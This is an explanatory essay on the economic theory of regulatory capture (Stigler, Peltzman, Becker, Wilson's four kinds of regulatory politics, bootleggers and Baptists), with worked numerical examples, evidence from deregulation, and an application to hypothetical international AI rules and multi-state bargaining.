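Peltzman thought this might explain an odd feature of American regulation. Governments had controlled prices or entry in apparent natural monopolies, such as railways, electricity and telephones, and also in industries with many competitors, such as trucking, taxis, barbering and farming. They had mostly not done so in industries between these extremes. He admitted that the model could not explain why so many competitive shops and manufacturers also had no such controls.

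Growth and falling costs make regulation more attractive because they create more wealth to share out. If demand in the example rises to 120 − p, the gain from regulating a competitive industry rises from 1,067 to 1,667. If demand stays the same but the unit cost falls from 20 to 10, the gain is 1,350. Peltzman noted that new regulation had often arrived while an industry was growing quickly, as with electricity and telephones early in the twentieth century, trucking and airlines in the 1930s and 1940s, and drugs and cars in the 1960s. He called the pattern suggestive and said it needed a proper test.

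### Growth, slumps and shared losses

Growth also tilts regulation towards consumers. This prediction depends on diminishing returns, which the fixed weights leave out. When profits are already high, another dollar of profit wins less gratitude, so the politician uses part of the new wealth to keep prices down. In the example with higher demand, the price would rise to 53.33 if the weight on profit stayed at 2, but the politician would choose 50.77 if higher profits reduced the weight to 1.8.

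The same reasoning works in reverse when an industry suffers a loss. Suppose the original industry has to pay a new fixed cost of 400. An unregulated monopolist would keep its price the same, because a fixed cost does not change the most profitable price. But a politician may find that producers with lower profits respond more strongly to help. If the weight on profit rises from 2 to 2.3, the politician's best price goes up from 46.67 to 48.89. Consumers then cover part of the loss through the higher price, and profit falls to 1,077 instead of the 1,022 it would have been at the old price.

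Regulation should therefore protect producers more in a depression and consumers more in a boom. Peltzman used this to explain why the United States, despite its long-standing laws against price-fixing, let firms coordinate prices through the National Recovery Administration during the Depression. He did not see this as a change of principle, because the balance between producers and consumers that wins the most support depends on the state of the economy.

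Sharing losses and gains this way should also make regulated firms' profits steadier. Peltzman ran a rough test of this using share prices. After federal regulation of railways began in 1887, the volatility of railway shares fell from 1.16 times that of industrial shares to 0.85 times. The fall was in the direction the theory predicts, but neither it nor the other differences he measured were statistically significant.

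The model implies that regulation should favour consumers where demand responds strongly to price or where unit costs fall as output grows. In farming, where demand responds little to price, rules had long favoured producers, as the model would suggest. But Peltzman called it "obviously troublesome" that regulators had let airlines, railways, trucking and taxis operate as cartels, even though their unit costs stayed constant or fell as output grew.

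### Evidence from electricity and air fares

Evidence from electricity supply gives some support to the idea that regulators push down a monopoly's price. In 1962, Stigler and Claire Friedland compared American states with and without electricity regulation and found a price difference of less than 5 per cent. Many economists took this as a sign that regulation did little. In an essay for Chicago Booth Review (1993), Peltzman reported that the original calculation contained a coding mistake and used the wrong kind of logarithm. With the errors corrected, regulated prices were about a quarter lower. The estimate was still statistically weak, and later studies have superseded it. A public-interest regulator would have lowered the price too, so the result is stronger evidence against pure capture than for Peltzman's model.

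Air fares offered a sharper test of the model, which implies that a regulator will keep prices similar even when some customers cost more to serve, because each group that pays a high price is a source of opposition. Customers who are expensive to serve will then pay less, relative to cost, than customers who are cheap to serve, which economists call cross-subsidy. For example, an electricity company may have to charge the same rate in the countryside as in the city, although rural lines cost more per household.

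Flying costs less per mile on a long flight than on a short one. An airline seeking only the highest profit would raise its margin with distance up to about 600 miles, as road and rail travel became less practical. Beyond that distance, airlines faced little competition from road and rail, so they would have no reason to keep raising the margin. A regulator who shared the savings from long flights among all passengers would let the margin keep rising beyond 600 miles.

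Peltzman examined 29 airline routes, using another economist's cost estimates for 1968. The ratio of fare to cost rose by about 0.17 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in distance, at the same rate above 600 miles as below. This was strong evidence for his model over simple profit-seeking. When he repeated the test with figures for 1974, the pattern had vanished. The Civil Aeronautics Board had decided that fares should follow costs, and had let fares on the shortest flights more than double while those on the longest rose by less than 30 per cent. Peltzman wrote that his model offered no insight into the change.

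Cross-subsidy gives regulators a reason to keep out new firms. An entrant would go after the customers who are cheap to serve, and the incumbents would lose the profits that subsidize the other customers. A regulator may therefore restrict entry even if the incumbents have not asked for it.

A rule can also bring opposed groups into the same coalition. Peltzman described research by Robert Leone and John Jackson on pollution rules for American paper mills. Members of Congress with large mills in their districts did not fight stricter rules, contrary to what one might expect. Leone and Jackson found that the rules effectively taxed new mills more heavily than established ones. If demand grew a little, the established mills would gain overall, and a rough estimate put their capital gains at $200 million. The losers were would-be competitors, who Peltzman remarked had no association in the Washington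 telephone directory.

### Becker on waste

In the worked example, consumers lose 1,778 when the price rises from the competitive level to the regulated one, but producers gain only 1,422. The remaining 356 is a deadweight loss, meaning a loss to one group that no other group gains. It comes from sales that no longer take place because the price is too high.

The economist Gary Becker built his own theory around this loss. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, Becker (1983) modelled politics as a contest between groups that receive subsidies and groups that pay for them. When a transfer becomes more wasteful, the recipients get less of each dollar taken from the payers, so they have less reason to press for it. The payers lose more for each dollar the recipients get, so they have more reason to resist.

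Each further price increase is more wasteful than the last. Raising the price in the example from 20 to 21 costs consumers 79.5 and gives producers 79, so consumers lose about $1.01 for each dollar producers gain. Raising it from 45 to 46 costs consumers 54.5 and gives producers 29, a loss of about $1.88 for each dollar gained. At some point consumers' resistance stops the increase.

Becker's reasoning also allows for some beneficial regulation. A rule that corrects a market failure creates new wealth, so its supporters gain more for each dollar its opponents lose. It should therefore have a better chance of being adopted than a rule that only transfers money. On this view, competition for political favours produces both useful regulation and subsidies for the powerful.

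Baily notes that this helps explain why governments leave most competitive industries alone, which Peltzman's model could not do. If there is no market failure to correct, raising prices is pure waste and will provoke opposition. But trucking and taxis were also competitive industries, and they had been regulated for decades. Becker's mechanism also works only if the people who pay push back, and the companies that shipped freight had hardly done so in 1971.

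### Deregulation as a test

The United States removed controls in the late 1970s and early 1980s. If producers and politicians had benefited from those controls, it was not obvious why they had allowed their removal.

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, replied that the theory could predict repeal as well as regulation. Under the theory, regulation should end when it no longer yields enough to be worth defending. The public-interest view instead predicts that regulation will end when technology or market conditions remove the failure that justified it. Peltzman compared both predictions with what happened in seven industries. The table is based on Baily's summary of the results.

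| Industry | What had happened before the change | Peltzman's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | Competition from trucks had wiped out the benefits of regulation by the early 1970s | Fits the economic theory |
| Airlines | Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights; the share of seats filled fell from 63% in the 1950s to 48% in the early 1970s | Fits the economic theory |
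| Stockbroking | Brokers spent their fixed commissions on services for large clients, who had also begun to trade outside the New York Stock Exchange | Fits the economic theory |
| Banking | Limits on interest rates drove savers to unregulated rivals | Fits the economic theory |
| Oil | World prices soared, and controls and a special tax passed part of the producers' gain to consumers | Consistent with the economic theory |
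| Long-distance telephones | Microwave links made it practical for several companies to compete | Fits the public-interest view better |
| Trucking | Unionised workers still earned a premium of more than 30%, and it was growing | Does not fit the economic theory |

Roger Noll and Michael Levine, the two economists who discussed the paper, disputed several of the five results out of seven that seemed to support the theory. They argued that airlines and telephone companies had been gaining more from regulation, not less, when it ended, and pointed out that the railways had been losing money for years before deregulation. If the theory allows a rule to survive for years after it stops being profitable, it can't predict well when the rule will end. Noll also complained that Peltzman had considered only two theories and left out others, such as those based on how legislatures vote.

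Joskow, Noll and colleagues (1994), in *Economic Regulation*, observe that the industries had little in common yet changed at about the same time, which they think was almost certainly more than coincidence. This timing is a difficulty for an account based on each industry's shrinking profits, because those profits would need to have shrunk at about the same time too.

The rival explanations are also incomplete. Many of the changes began under Jimmy Carter, whose appointees to the agencies included liberal Democrats, so the common explanation, a turn to free-market ideology under Ronald Reagan, does not account for them all. Another explanation credits economists, whose research had shown that regulation was wasteful. Joskow and Noll reply that influential studies of airlines, trucks and railways had appeared more than fifteen years before Congress acted on them, but they accept that the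 research mattered once inflation and slow growth had left politicians looking for something to try.

Trucking deregulation fits the economic theory worst, because the industry still had so much to lose. Langlois (2021), in *An Elephants' Graveyard*, reports that a licence to operate a route was worth about half a million dollars in the mid-1970s, at 1982 prices. Income above the competitive level came to around 15 per cent of revenue. Congress deregulated trucking in 1980 even though the truckers and their union were still lobbying hard against it.

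In Langlois's account, the decisive change was in who needed Congress to act. For years the industry's allies in Congress had only to block reform. Presidents Ford and Carter then appointed commissioners who favoured competition, and the Interstate Commerce Commission began to loosen its own rules. The industry now needed a new law to stop the commission, and Carter threatened to veto any bill that did too little to free the market. After the Motor Carrier Act of 1980, the value of a licence fell to nothing, and the number of authorised carriers grew from 17,000 to more than 40,000 in ten years.

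Peltzman's model cannot represent a manoeuvre of this kind, because a single politician makes every decision in it. The model can show how the best bargain changes as an industry's circumstances change, but not whether Congress, the president or an agency will be able to make the new bargain, or which of them can block it.

### What remains of Stigler's claim

Stigler came to accept the broader theory, in which regulators serve several groups at once. For the fiftieth anniversary of the 1971 article, Peltzman went back to its best-known sentence, which claimed both that industries acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit".

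Peltzman gave up most of the first claim because industries so often fight new regulation. In a 2022 article quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he cited the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the 1930s, and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s.

Peltzman kept a weaker form of the second claim. Once a regulator exists, the industry "usually plays a prominent role in what these agencies do", but it does not necessarily get the rules that would be most profitable for it. In his essay in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, he added that officials will listen to the industry in any case, while any other group has to organise and apply pressure to have influence.

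This version covers rules that an industry never wanted. Banks did not ask for the Dodd–Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 to make the financial system safer. But complying is expensive, large banks can afford it more easily than small ones, and many small banks have since left the business. Peltzman also used the term "reverse capture" for cases in which the government creates the industry, as it has with biofuels.

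## When industry loses: Wilson's four kinds of regulatory politics

Peltzman came to accept that industries often fight new regulation and lose. The political scientist James Q. Wilson had already tried to work out when this happens. He doubted that industries had simply captured American regulatory agencies, so in the late 1970s he sent some of his students to find out how the agencies set their goals and settled conflicts. Wilson edited the resulting book, *The Politics of Regulation* (1980).

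The book covers nine regulatory programmes, from airline routes to workplace safety. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, reports that Wilson found capture theory much too simple but did not replace it with another general theory. He thought a single explanation of regulatory politics would be about as helpful as a single explanation of disease. Instead, he offered a way to sort policies by who bears the burden and who benefits.

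### Who pays and who gains

Wilson called a cost or benefit concentrated when it falls on a few people or firms, and diffuse when it is spread over many. Combining the two types of cost with the two types of benefit gives four kinds of politics. The cases in the table come from earlier versions of the scheme, which *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes.

| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
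|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: unions and employers dispute what counts as an unfair labour practice | Entrepreneurial politics: Congress passes car safety laws in the 1960s despite the industry's objections |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: the government subsidises a particular product | Majoritarian politics: most people pay for social security and most can benefit |

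Client politics is the situation Stigler described. The industry seeks protection from competition, and both the industry and its regulator try to avoid attention so that the people who pay for this protection have no reason to organise. If the arrangement becomes controversial, its defenders argue that limits on competition keep customers safe or prevent fraud.

In interest-group politics, both sides are organised, so neither can dominate permanently. The law works like a contract that each side keeps trying to renegotiate, looking for allies and often going to court.

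Entrepreneurial politics is more moralistic. Politicians can gain a good deal by attacking a harmful business practice, and they have little reason to compromise, because compromise would weaken the bill's moral appeal. Majoritarian politics is usually quieter. Wilson left it out of his 1974 study of business regulation. Gustavsson compares it to insurance and expects little conflict except over how much government should do.

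### How an issue changes type

Wilson's scheme is based on how people perceive the costs and benefits that fall on them. A company that wrongly expects a rule to ruin it will still fight the rule, and people who do not know that a rule protects them will not defend it.

People's view of who gains and who loses from a policy also depends on what they compare it with. Gustavsson's example is a proposal to cut a Swedish tax rate on higher incomes from 65 to 60 per cent. Compared with having no income tax, a 60 per cent rate takes money from a few people to benefit many. But Swedes debating the cut would see it as a favour to a few at everyone else's expense.

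The legal scholar Peter Schuck raised a harder problem, which DeLong calls crucial. Often nobody knows how a policy's costs and benefits will be distributed, and Wilson's scheme then gives no clear prediction.

A scandal can change perceptions without changing the actual costs. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* tested this in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) surveyed people about their political views and later showed some of them news coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook data. In all four countries, the coverage made people angrier, more supportive of technology regulation and more likely to consider the issue important.

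People who came to see the issue as more important were also more willing to take political action, although this was only a correlation. The experiment measured opinions, and public anger does not always lead to a law. The Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, an interview with Culpepper and Lee, describes the record of policy change after scandals as mixed, especially in the United States.

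Campaigners and politicians can also change who bears the costs. For this reason, the textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* keeps Wilson's four names but sorts issues by whether supporters and opponents are organised. It argues that the spread of costs and benefits is partly a result of politics, so an explanation of politics cannot start from it. The difference matters when a large group is well organised. The National Rifle Association, for example, has members across many American states but can reward and punish politicians as effectively as a small industry.

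### How a law passes over an industry's objections

Entrepreneurial politics usually begins with a crisis or a change in public opinion. Wilson thought organised groups could rarely produce such a change by themselves, and that it took dramatic events, unusual leadership, new political elites or ideas that spread gradually through the mass media.

Someone then has to turn public concern into pressure on legislators. A policy entrepreneur is a person or organisation that works to change policy, in this case for people who are not organised. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader is the best-known American example. Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* draws on the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold, who argued that Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer rather than trying to organise consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. Journalists reported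 the labels, and candidates used them against sitting members. After Nader had roused voters a few times, the label alone was enough to worry legislators.

This avoids much of Olson's problem, because voters only have to remember the label when they vote, without joining or paying for anything. Environmental groups copied the method by publishing a list of the legislators with the worst records, the "Dirty Dozen".

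Politicians may then compete to impose the stricter law. In 1970, Senator Edmund Muskie was the leading candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination and had made air pollution his main issue. President Nixon tried to outdo him by proposing binding national standards for air quality. Muskie, whom campaigners had also criticised, responded with a tougher bill, which became the Clean Air Act. It required a 90 per cent cut in emissions from new cars.

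The danger comes later, when the public loses interest. The political scientist Marver Bernstein described this in 1955, well before Stigler's article. He argued that most regulatory laws come from short periods of agitation. Once the agitation passes, the regulator no longer has help from the public or political leaders in its disputes, but it still faces the industry every day. It starts to avoid conflict and eventually gives in to the firms it regulates.

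The reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew this argument and tried to prevent a repeat. They wrote detailed rules and strict deadlines into environmental laws and gave citizens the right to sue. Congressional committees also kept watch, and officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) appeared before them 50 to 100 times a year in the 1970s and 1980s. Melnick judges that the reformers largely succeeded, because regulation became stricter over time and companies had to spend enormous sums on pollution control.

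The campaigning groups survived too, which Olson's theory does not predict. The Sierra Club grew from 180,000 members in 1980 to about 553,000 a decade later. Some groups offered calendars and discounts, and several relied at first on foundation grants. But Melnick thinks that in the long run they depended on people who gave small sums because they believed in the cause.

Policy entrepreneurs can also attack an industry's existing privileges. Noll and Owen argue in *What Makes Reform Happen?* that a fully captured agency is an attractive target for any politician who owes the industry nothing. In 1974, Senator Edward Kennedy began investigating the Civil Aeronautics Board and hired a law professor, Stephen Breyer, to organise the hearings. People hurt by the board's policies could rally behind Kennedy without first forming a group.

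Many policy entrepreneurs fail. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the economist Anat Admati campaigned for better bank regulation, first with a small group of academics and then through a book written with Martin Hellwig. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Admati reports that the book won much praise but had limited effect on policy. Although there had been a crisis and the campaigners knew their subject, the rules were so complex that few voters could tell whether a politician had supported good ones.

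### Whether Stigler's theory can absorb these cases

Olson's reasoning implies that a few large car makers should have defeated millions of drivers. The car safety laws also do not fit Stigler's rule that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. Stigler's followers have two main replies.

One defense of the economic theory is that it included voters all along. In Peltzman's model, politicians give consumers more when consumers react more strongly to their losses, and a scandal could strengthen that reaction. This is a reasonable extension, but it predicts little unless someone can measure the public's attention before the law passes. Weingast (1981), in *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation*, found the model better suited to agencies that regulate one industry, such as airlines, than to agencies such as the EPA, which regulate many industries and answer to more diffuse groups.

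The other reply is that some part of industry must have gained. In Leone and Jackson's example of paper mills, stricter pollution rules were expected to hurt new mills more than established ones. However, Noll and Owen point out that established firms had been among the loudest opponents of environmental laws in the 1960s, and began to defend the rules only once these were in force and kept out competitors. They think both positions may have been rational, because the initial cost of complying could have exceeded the later benefit. If so, the benefit explains why the rules lasted but not why Congress passed them.

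Benson, Greenhut and Holcombe note in *Interest Groups and the Antitrust Paradox* that in 1985 Stigler himself did not find the interest-group theory completely convincing for antitrust, the body of law against monopolies and cartels.

Wilson's scheme has a weakness similar to that of Peltzman's model. An analyst who already knows the outcome can label any industry defeat entrepreneurial politics and any industry victory client politics. The scheme is useful only if the analyst classifies the case before knowing the outcome, using evidence about who expects to bear the costs and who is following the issue.

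### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle's account of regulation includes both the moral campaign and the hidden commercial interest. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they closed their legal competitors for a day.

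In a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the idea a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the rule, and the bootleggers use some of their expected profits to help get it passed. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to.

The two groups want different details in the law. A bootlegger gains only if the law stops legal Sunday sales without stopping people from drinking. Yandle therefore advised looking at how a rule works, such as whether it exempts existing plants or requires one particular technology. In 1977, Congress required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. This took away the advantage of cleaner western coal. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups supported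 the rule.

A company can also profit from a rule that restricts it. When the American government protected the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s, the timber company Weyerhaeuser had to limit logging on 320,000 acres of its land. But the restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest, and timber prices rose sharply. The company's profit in the first quarter of 1992 was 81 per cent higher than a year earlier.

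Yandle thought that a durable rule of this kind needed both partners. Melnick considers the bootleggers junior partners, who seldom start a campaign and cannot preserve a rule for long after the Baptists lose influence. Makers of ethanol and methanol, for example, struggled to get their way in Congress because their self-interest was too obvious. American producers of ozone-destroying chemicals were slow to support the ozone treaty, although they later stood to profit from it. These cases support Melnick's view of who starts a campaign, but they do not settle who writes the details, where an industry's technical knowledge gives it an advantage.

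Wansley (2015) argues that when powerful private interests oppose a rule that would benefit the public, the best strategy is sometimes to "fight fire with fire". For some reformers, that might mean allying with a bootlegger, a private interest that would profit from the rule.

### Four kinds of international AI rule

Wilson's scheme can be applied to AI rules before anyone knows how they will turn out. The four rules below are simplified examples of what states might agree on.

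**A licence to train large models.** Suppose a company needed a licence to train a model above a certain size, and getting one required expensive testing and security. This looks like client politics. The official benefit would be safety for everyone, but incumbents could afford the licence and would face fewer competitors. Customers might pay slightly more without knowing why, and the companies that the licence kept out could not lobby if they did not exist yet.

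AI licensing would become interest-group politics if the losers organised. They might include smaller developers, companies that publish their models for others to use, or governments that want a national AI industry. If the licensing body could also refuse or withdraw an incumbent's licence, incumbents would have much more to fear, and the politics would become entrepreneurial. Licensing is also likely to attract both "bootleggers", who profit from a rule, and "Baptists", who support it on principle, so the details deserve attention. An exemption for existing models, or a size limit that only newcomers would find hard to meet, would suggest that incumbents had influenced the rule.

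A binding safety limit on a handful of AI developers would be an especially difficult case of entrepreneurial politics. For example, an agreement might forbid the release of any model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. A few companies would lose sales or have to delay products, while billions of people would each be a little safer. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives future victims of gun violence as an example of a group that cannot organise, because they do not know who they are. The same is true of the future victims of an AI disaster. Many people tell pollsters that AI worries them, but this general worry does not yet amount to demand for a particular limit.

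The scheme therefore predicts that such a limit will probably have to wait for a crisis and will be at risk afterwards. A rule adopted through entrepreneurial politics could later be weakened through client politics, because relaxing it would bring large gains to a few developers and a small loss to everyone else.

Developers might support a limit if it also stopped their rivals from catching up, which would move it towards client politics from the start. The limit would move towards majoritarian politics if it took away services that many people used and missed. Schuck's objection is strongest here, because nobody can say with confidence how much harm the limit would prevent or how much profit it would cost, so much would depend on whose estimate people believed.

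**A rule that sets developers against another industry.** If developers had to pay for the copyrighted works they use in training, large publishers and record companies would gain at their expense. Both sides have money and lawyers, so this is interest-group politics. The likely result would be a detailed bargain, followed by lawsuits and repeated attempts to change the terms. A limit on exports of AI chips could produce a similar conflict, because chipmakers would lose sales while domestic developers would gain an advantage over foreign rivals that could no longer buy the chips.

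The copyright dispute could become client politics if the two sides settled. Large developers that had already paid for access to books and music might then favour a strict rule, because a new company would have to buy the same access before it had any income. Publishers would like the rule too. Newcomers would bear the cost, as would customers through higher prices, and neither group would have taken part in the settlement.

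States might impose a general duty on all users, such as requiring anyone who publishes a realistic AI-generated video to label it. This would give each user a little more work and make everyone a little less likely to be fooled. This is majoritarian politics, so neither side should lobby much, and there may be little effort to enforce the rule.

Enforcement could change that. Officials cannot easily pursue millions of users, so they might make a few large platforms responsible for missing labels. The costs would then be concentrated, and the platforms would fight the rule. If users had to buy an approved labelling tool, its makers would have a reason to lobby for the rule. A duty on users could also benefit the companies that develop the models, if governments adopted it instead of a duty on those companies. That would be client politics, even though the rule would hardly mention the companies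 it benefited.

### Who speaks for the public when there is no world electorate

Nader's method depended on legislators who could lose their seats, but the diplomats and officials who negotiate international rules do not stand for election. Mattli and Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation*, argue that special interests can capture regulation more easily at the global level than anywhere else. They also describe improvements in human rights, shipping safety and global finance, so capture is not inevitable there.

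National politicians are the most obvious candidates for the role, because they do have voters. A president or prime minister could make AI safety a personal cause, as Muskie did with air pollution, and press other governments to agree. This would work best if voters in several countries became concerned at once. The experiment by Culpepper and colleagues suggests they might, since coverage of one scandal changed opinion in all four countries it covered. But all four are wealthy democracies, and a scandal would not threaten a government that faces no competitive elections.

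Campaigning organisations can work in many countries at once and take a complaint from one government to the next. In Julien Daubanes's model, a regulator influenced by an industry may approve a harmful project, which a non-governmental organisation then opposes. This opposition sometimes makes society better off. To campaign on AI, such organisations would have to explain technical rules to the public, which Admati's campaign struggled to do.

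Officials and scientists could also take the lead. Melnick credits the EPA with a central part in creating Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste. The staff of an international body might promote AI rules in the same way, and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI could supply evidence. But both would need governments to act, and governments decide how much money and authority such bodies have.

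Green (2017), in *Policy entrepreneurship in climate governance*, quotes a definition of "governance entrepreneurs" as people and organisations that try to change who makes the rules instead of changing a particular rule. In AI, they might set up a forum for testing models or persuade companies to accept a common standard. Neither requires a treaty, but a developer that accepts a standard voluntarily can usually abandon it.

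Any of these entrepreneurs might get a rule adopted after a crisis. Protecting the rule once attention faded would be harder, because international politics mostly lacks the safeguards that American reformers relied on. Few treaties let ordinary citizens sue to enforce them, and no elected committee can summon the responsible officials several times a month.

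## What changes when several states make the rule

Stigler and Peltzman wrote about a single government with its own voters and industries and the power to enforce its rules throughout the country. No government has that power over other states. Customers abroad have no vote, any state can refuse to take part, and companies can move or sell from somewhere else. People who want stricter rules have to organise in several countries at once, and no politician answers to all of them. Some of these differences help an industry and others hurt it, so the theory does not imply that industries gain more from international rules than from national ones.

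### Customers who live abroad

The politician in Peltzman's model holds the price down to keep consumers' support, but customers in another country have none to offer. In the earlier worked example, the politician's support was twice the profit plus the consumer surplus, and the best price was 46.67. Suppose now that all the producers and half the customers live in one country, while the other half of the customers live in a second country. The first government counts all of the profit but only half of the consumer surplus:

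support = 2 × profit + ½ × consumer surplus.

This is greatest where 2(120 − 2p) = ½(100 − p), which gives p = 54.29. If every customer lived abroad, the government would give consumer surplus no weight and would choose the monopoly price of 60, as the industry would.

The second country has customers but no producers, and foreign producers cannot vote there. Its government therefore counts only consumer surplus and wants a price of 20, the lowest at which any producer would stay in business. An industry can expect more sympathy from governments where it produces than from those where it only sells.

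| Price | Support for the producing country's government | Support for the other government | Combined (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 46.67 | 3,556 | 711 | 4,267 |
| 54.29 | 3,657 | 522 | 4,180 |
| 60 | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |

If the producing country decides alone, the price is 54.29. With a cut to 46.67, its government would lose about 102 units of support and the other government would gain about 189. Both could gain if the second government offered something in return, such as a concession in another negotiation, that gave the first more than 102 units of support and lost the second less than 189. A bargain that maximises their combined support returns the price to 46.67, the price a single government would set, because the two governments together count all the profit and all the consumer surplus.

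Without compensation, the producing country has no reason to agree, and a poor country may have little to offer. The negotiating governments also ignore anyone whose government does not take part. Suppose a quarter of the customers live in the second country and another quarter in countries that take no part. The two negotiating governments then count only three-quarters of the consumer surplus, and their preferred price is 50.77. Many AI users could be in a similar position, because their governments have taken no part in the main international initiatives.

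The example assumes that both governments weigh producers against consumers in the same way, although one may care much less about its consumers than the other. It also treats the dispute as one over price alone, but a dangerous AI system could harm people who never bought or used it. A bargain between producers and customers could leave those people out even if every government took part.

### When every state has to agree

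A majority in a legislature can bind the minority, but a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it. Suppose five governments must all agree to a rule, and an industry has an even chance of persuading each one independently. The industry then has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one government to reject a rule it dislikes, but only a 3 per cent chance of getting all five to adopt a rule it wants.

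Real governments influence one another, and if one refuses, the other four may go ahead without it. Even so, the need for consent helps whoever prefers things as they are. It should make barriers to entry harder to obtain and help firms that want no rule or a weak one.

An industry's opponents can use the same power. In *The Political Economy of Deep Integration*, Maggi and Ossa (2021) recount how the Belgian region of Wallonia almost stopped a trade agreement between the European Union and Canada at the last minute. The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large trade agreement that many American companies had supported, and the remaining members had to revive it in a weaker form.

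Consent can be difficult within a country too, because the executive usually negotiates an agreement and the legislature then decides whether to approve it. *Trade Agreements in the Shadow of Lobbying* (Buzard, 2016) models what happens when companies can lobby the legislature to reject the deal. In the model, protected industries lobby less against an agreement that keeps tariffs higher, so negotiators set tariffs relatively high to improve the chance of ratification. An industry can therefore win a concession even when the legislature approves the agreement, and someone who looked only at the final vote would miss its influence.

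Once a rule is in force, the need for consent protects it. Congress could deregulate trucking by passing one law, but the parties to a treaty normally have to agree before they can change it. A state can often withdraw instead, though it may then lose other benefits of membership. The consent requirement would help preserve both a safety limit the public had lost interest in and a rule an industry had obtained for itself.

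### Why an industry may want a worldwide rule or none

In his 1971 article, Stigler compared regulation to a trade union, which cannot organise effectively in only one part of an integrated market. If junior business executives in one American state organised and pushed up their salaries, he argued, employers would recruit in other states and the higher pay would attract executives from elsewhere. He thought this pressure would be very difficult to resist.

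The same problem arises between countries. Suppose two countries each have half the producers and half the customers from the price example. Both governments want a price of 46.67, but neither can achieve it alone. If one fixes that price for its own firms while foreign firms sell at 20, customers will buy from abroad. That government would have to block imports or persuade the other government to fix the same price. Blocking an AI service delivered over the internet may be harder than stopping goods at a port.

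A costly rule hurts a country's firms more when other countries don't adopt it. Suppose the competitive price is 20 and a safety rule adds 5 to the cost of each unit. If only one country adopts the rule, its firms can no longer match that price and lose their customers to firms abroad. If every country adopts it, the competitive price rises to 25 and nobody gains an advantage. Firms already bound by the rule would therefore prefer it to apply everywhere or nowhere, while their foreign rivals would prefer it to keep binding only their competitors.

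Whether a global industry campaigns for a worldwide rule or against any rule should depend on what the rule does. Incumbents have a reason to want worldwide limits on new entrants, but less reason to want worldwide limits on their own conduct. A company's public support for global regulation is therefore hard to interpret. The company may want equal treatment or protection from newcomers, or it may expect the negotiations to fail and see little downside in supporting them.

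A jurisdiction with a large market can sometimes avoid the problem by regulating what companies sell there, wherever they make it, as the European Union does with its AI Act. Local developers are then at no disadvantage against foreign ones in that market.

Where a rule does depend on a company's location, the company can threaten to leave. Suppose the industry in the one-country example could move to a country that let it charge the monopoly price, and could still sell to the same customers. Its profit would rise from 1,422 to 1,600, so it would gain by moving if the move cost less than 178. A government that feared losing jobs and tax revenue might let it charge a higher price so that it would stay.

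An agreement among states can weaken this threat by leaving companies fewer places to move. Maggi and Ossa note that the agreement between the European Union and Canada forbids either side from lowering its labour or environmental standards to boost trade. Such a promise binds only the states that make it, so a company could still threaten to move to a country outside the agreement.

### Organising the public in several countries

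Working across borders makes little difference to Olson's calculation for a worldwide industry. In the earlier example, five firms stood to gain $1 billion from a rule, and a campaign cost $10 million. Campaigning in ten countries would cost $100 million, but if the rule raised prices in all ten, the gain would be $10 billion. Each firm's share would be $2 billion, so any one of them could still pay for the whole campaign.

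There would now be a billion consumers, each still with $10 at stake. They would speak different languages and follow different news, and many would never have heard of the negotiations. A large multinational company already has offices and lawyers in many of the countries involved, while a consumer campaign that starts in one country has to find partners in the others or start over in each.

Even so, people with small individual stakes have sometimes organised across borders. Maggi and Ossa describe the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization (WTO), which brought together trade unions, environmentalists and consumer groups. In 2015, an estimated 250,000 people marched in Berlin against the European Union's planned trade agreements with the United States and Canada. Most opponents objected to the parts on regulation and investment, not to international trade itself. Governments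 shelved the agreement with the United States after fierce opposition on both sides of the Atlantic.

These protesters wanted to stop something, so the need for every state's consent helped them. A campaign for a new limit on AI developers would be harder, because it would have to win in every important country.

Voters also find it harder to know whom to blame. A government that signs an international rule can tell its voters that the other governments insisted on it. If voters then blamed the government half as much, the weight on consumer surplus in the one-country example would fall from 1 to ½, and the best price would be 54.29, the same as when half the customers lived abroad.

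Divided responsibility also has a disadvantage for industry, because no single politician can deliver an international rule. A company that supports one government is helping to secure only part of the result.

### When lobbies from different countries want opposite things

Economists have worked out what lobbying does to an international bargain most carefully for trade. Earlier models of tariff negotiations mostly treated each government as a faithful servant of its nation. Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, instead gave each government an aim of the following kind:

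G = C + a·W

*C* is the total that organised industries contribute to politicians' campaigns, and *W* is the welfare of the average voter. The number *a* measures how much a dollar of welfare counts compared with a dollar of contributions, so contributions easily sway a government with a low *a*. Each industry lets politicians know, usually without putting it in writing, how much it will contribute under each possible policy.

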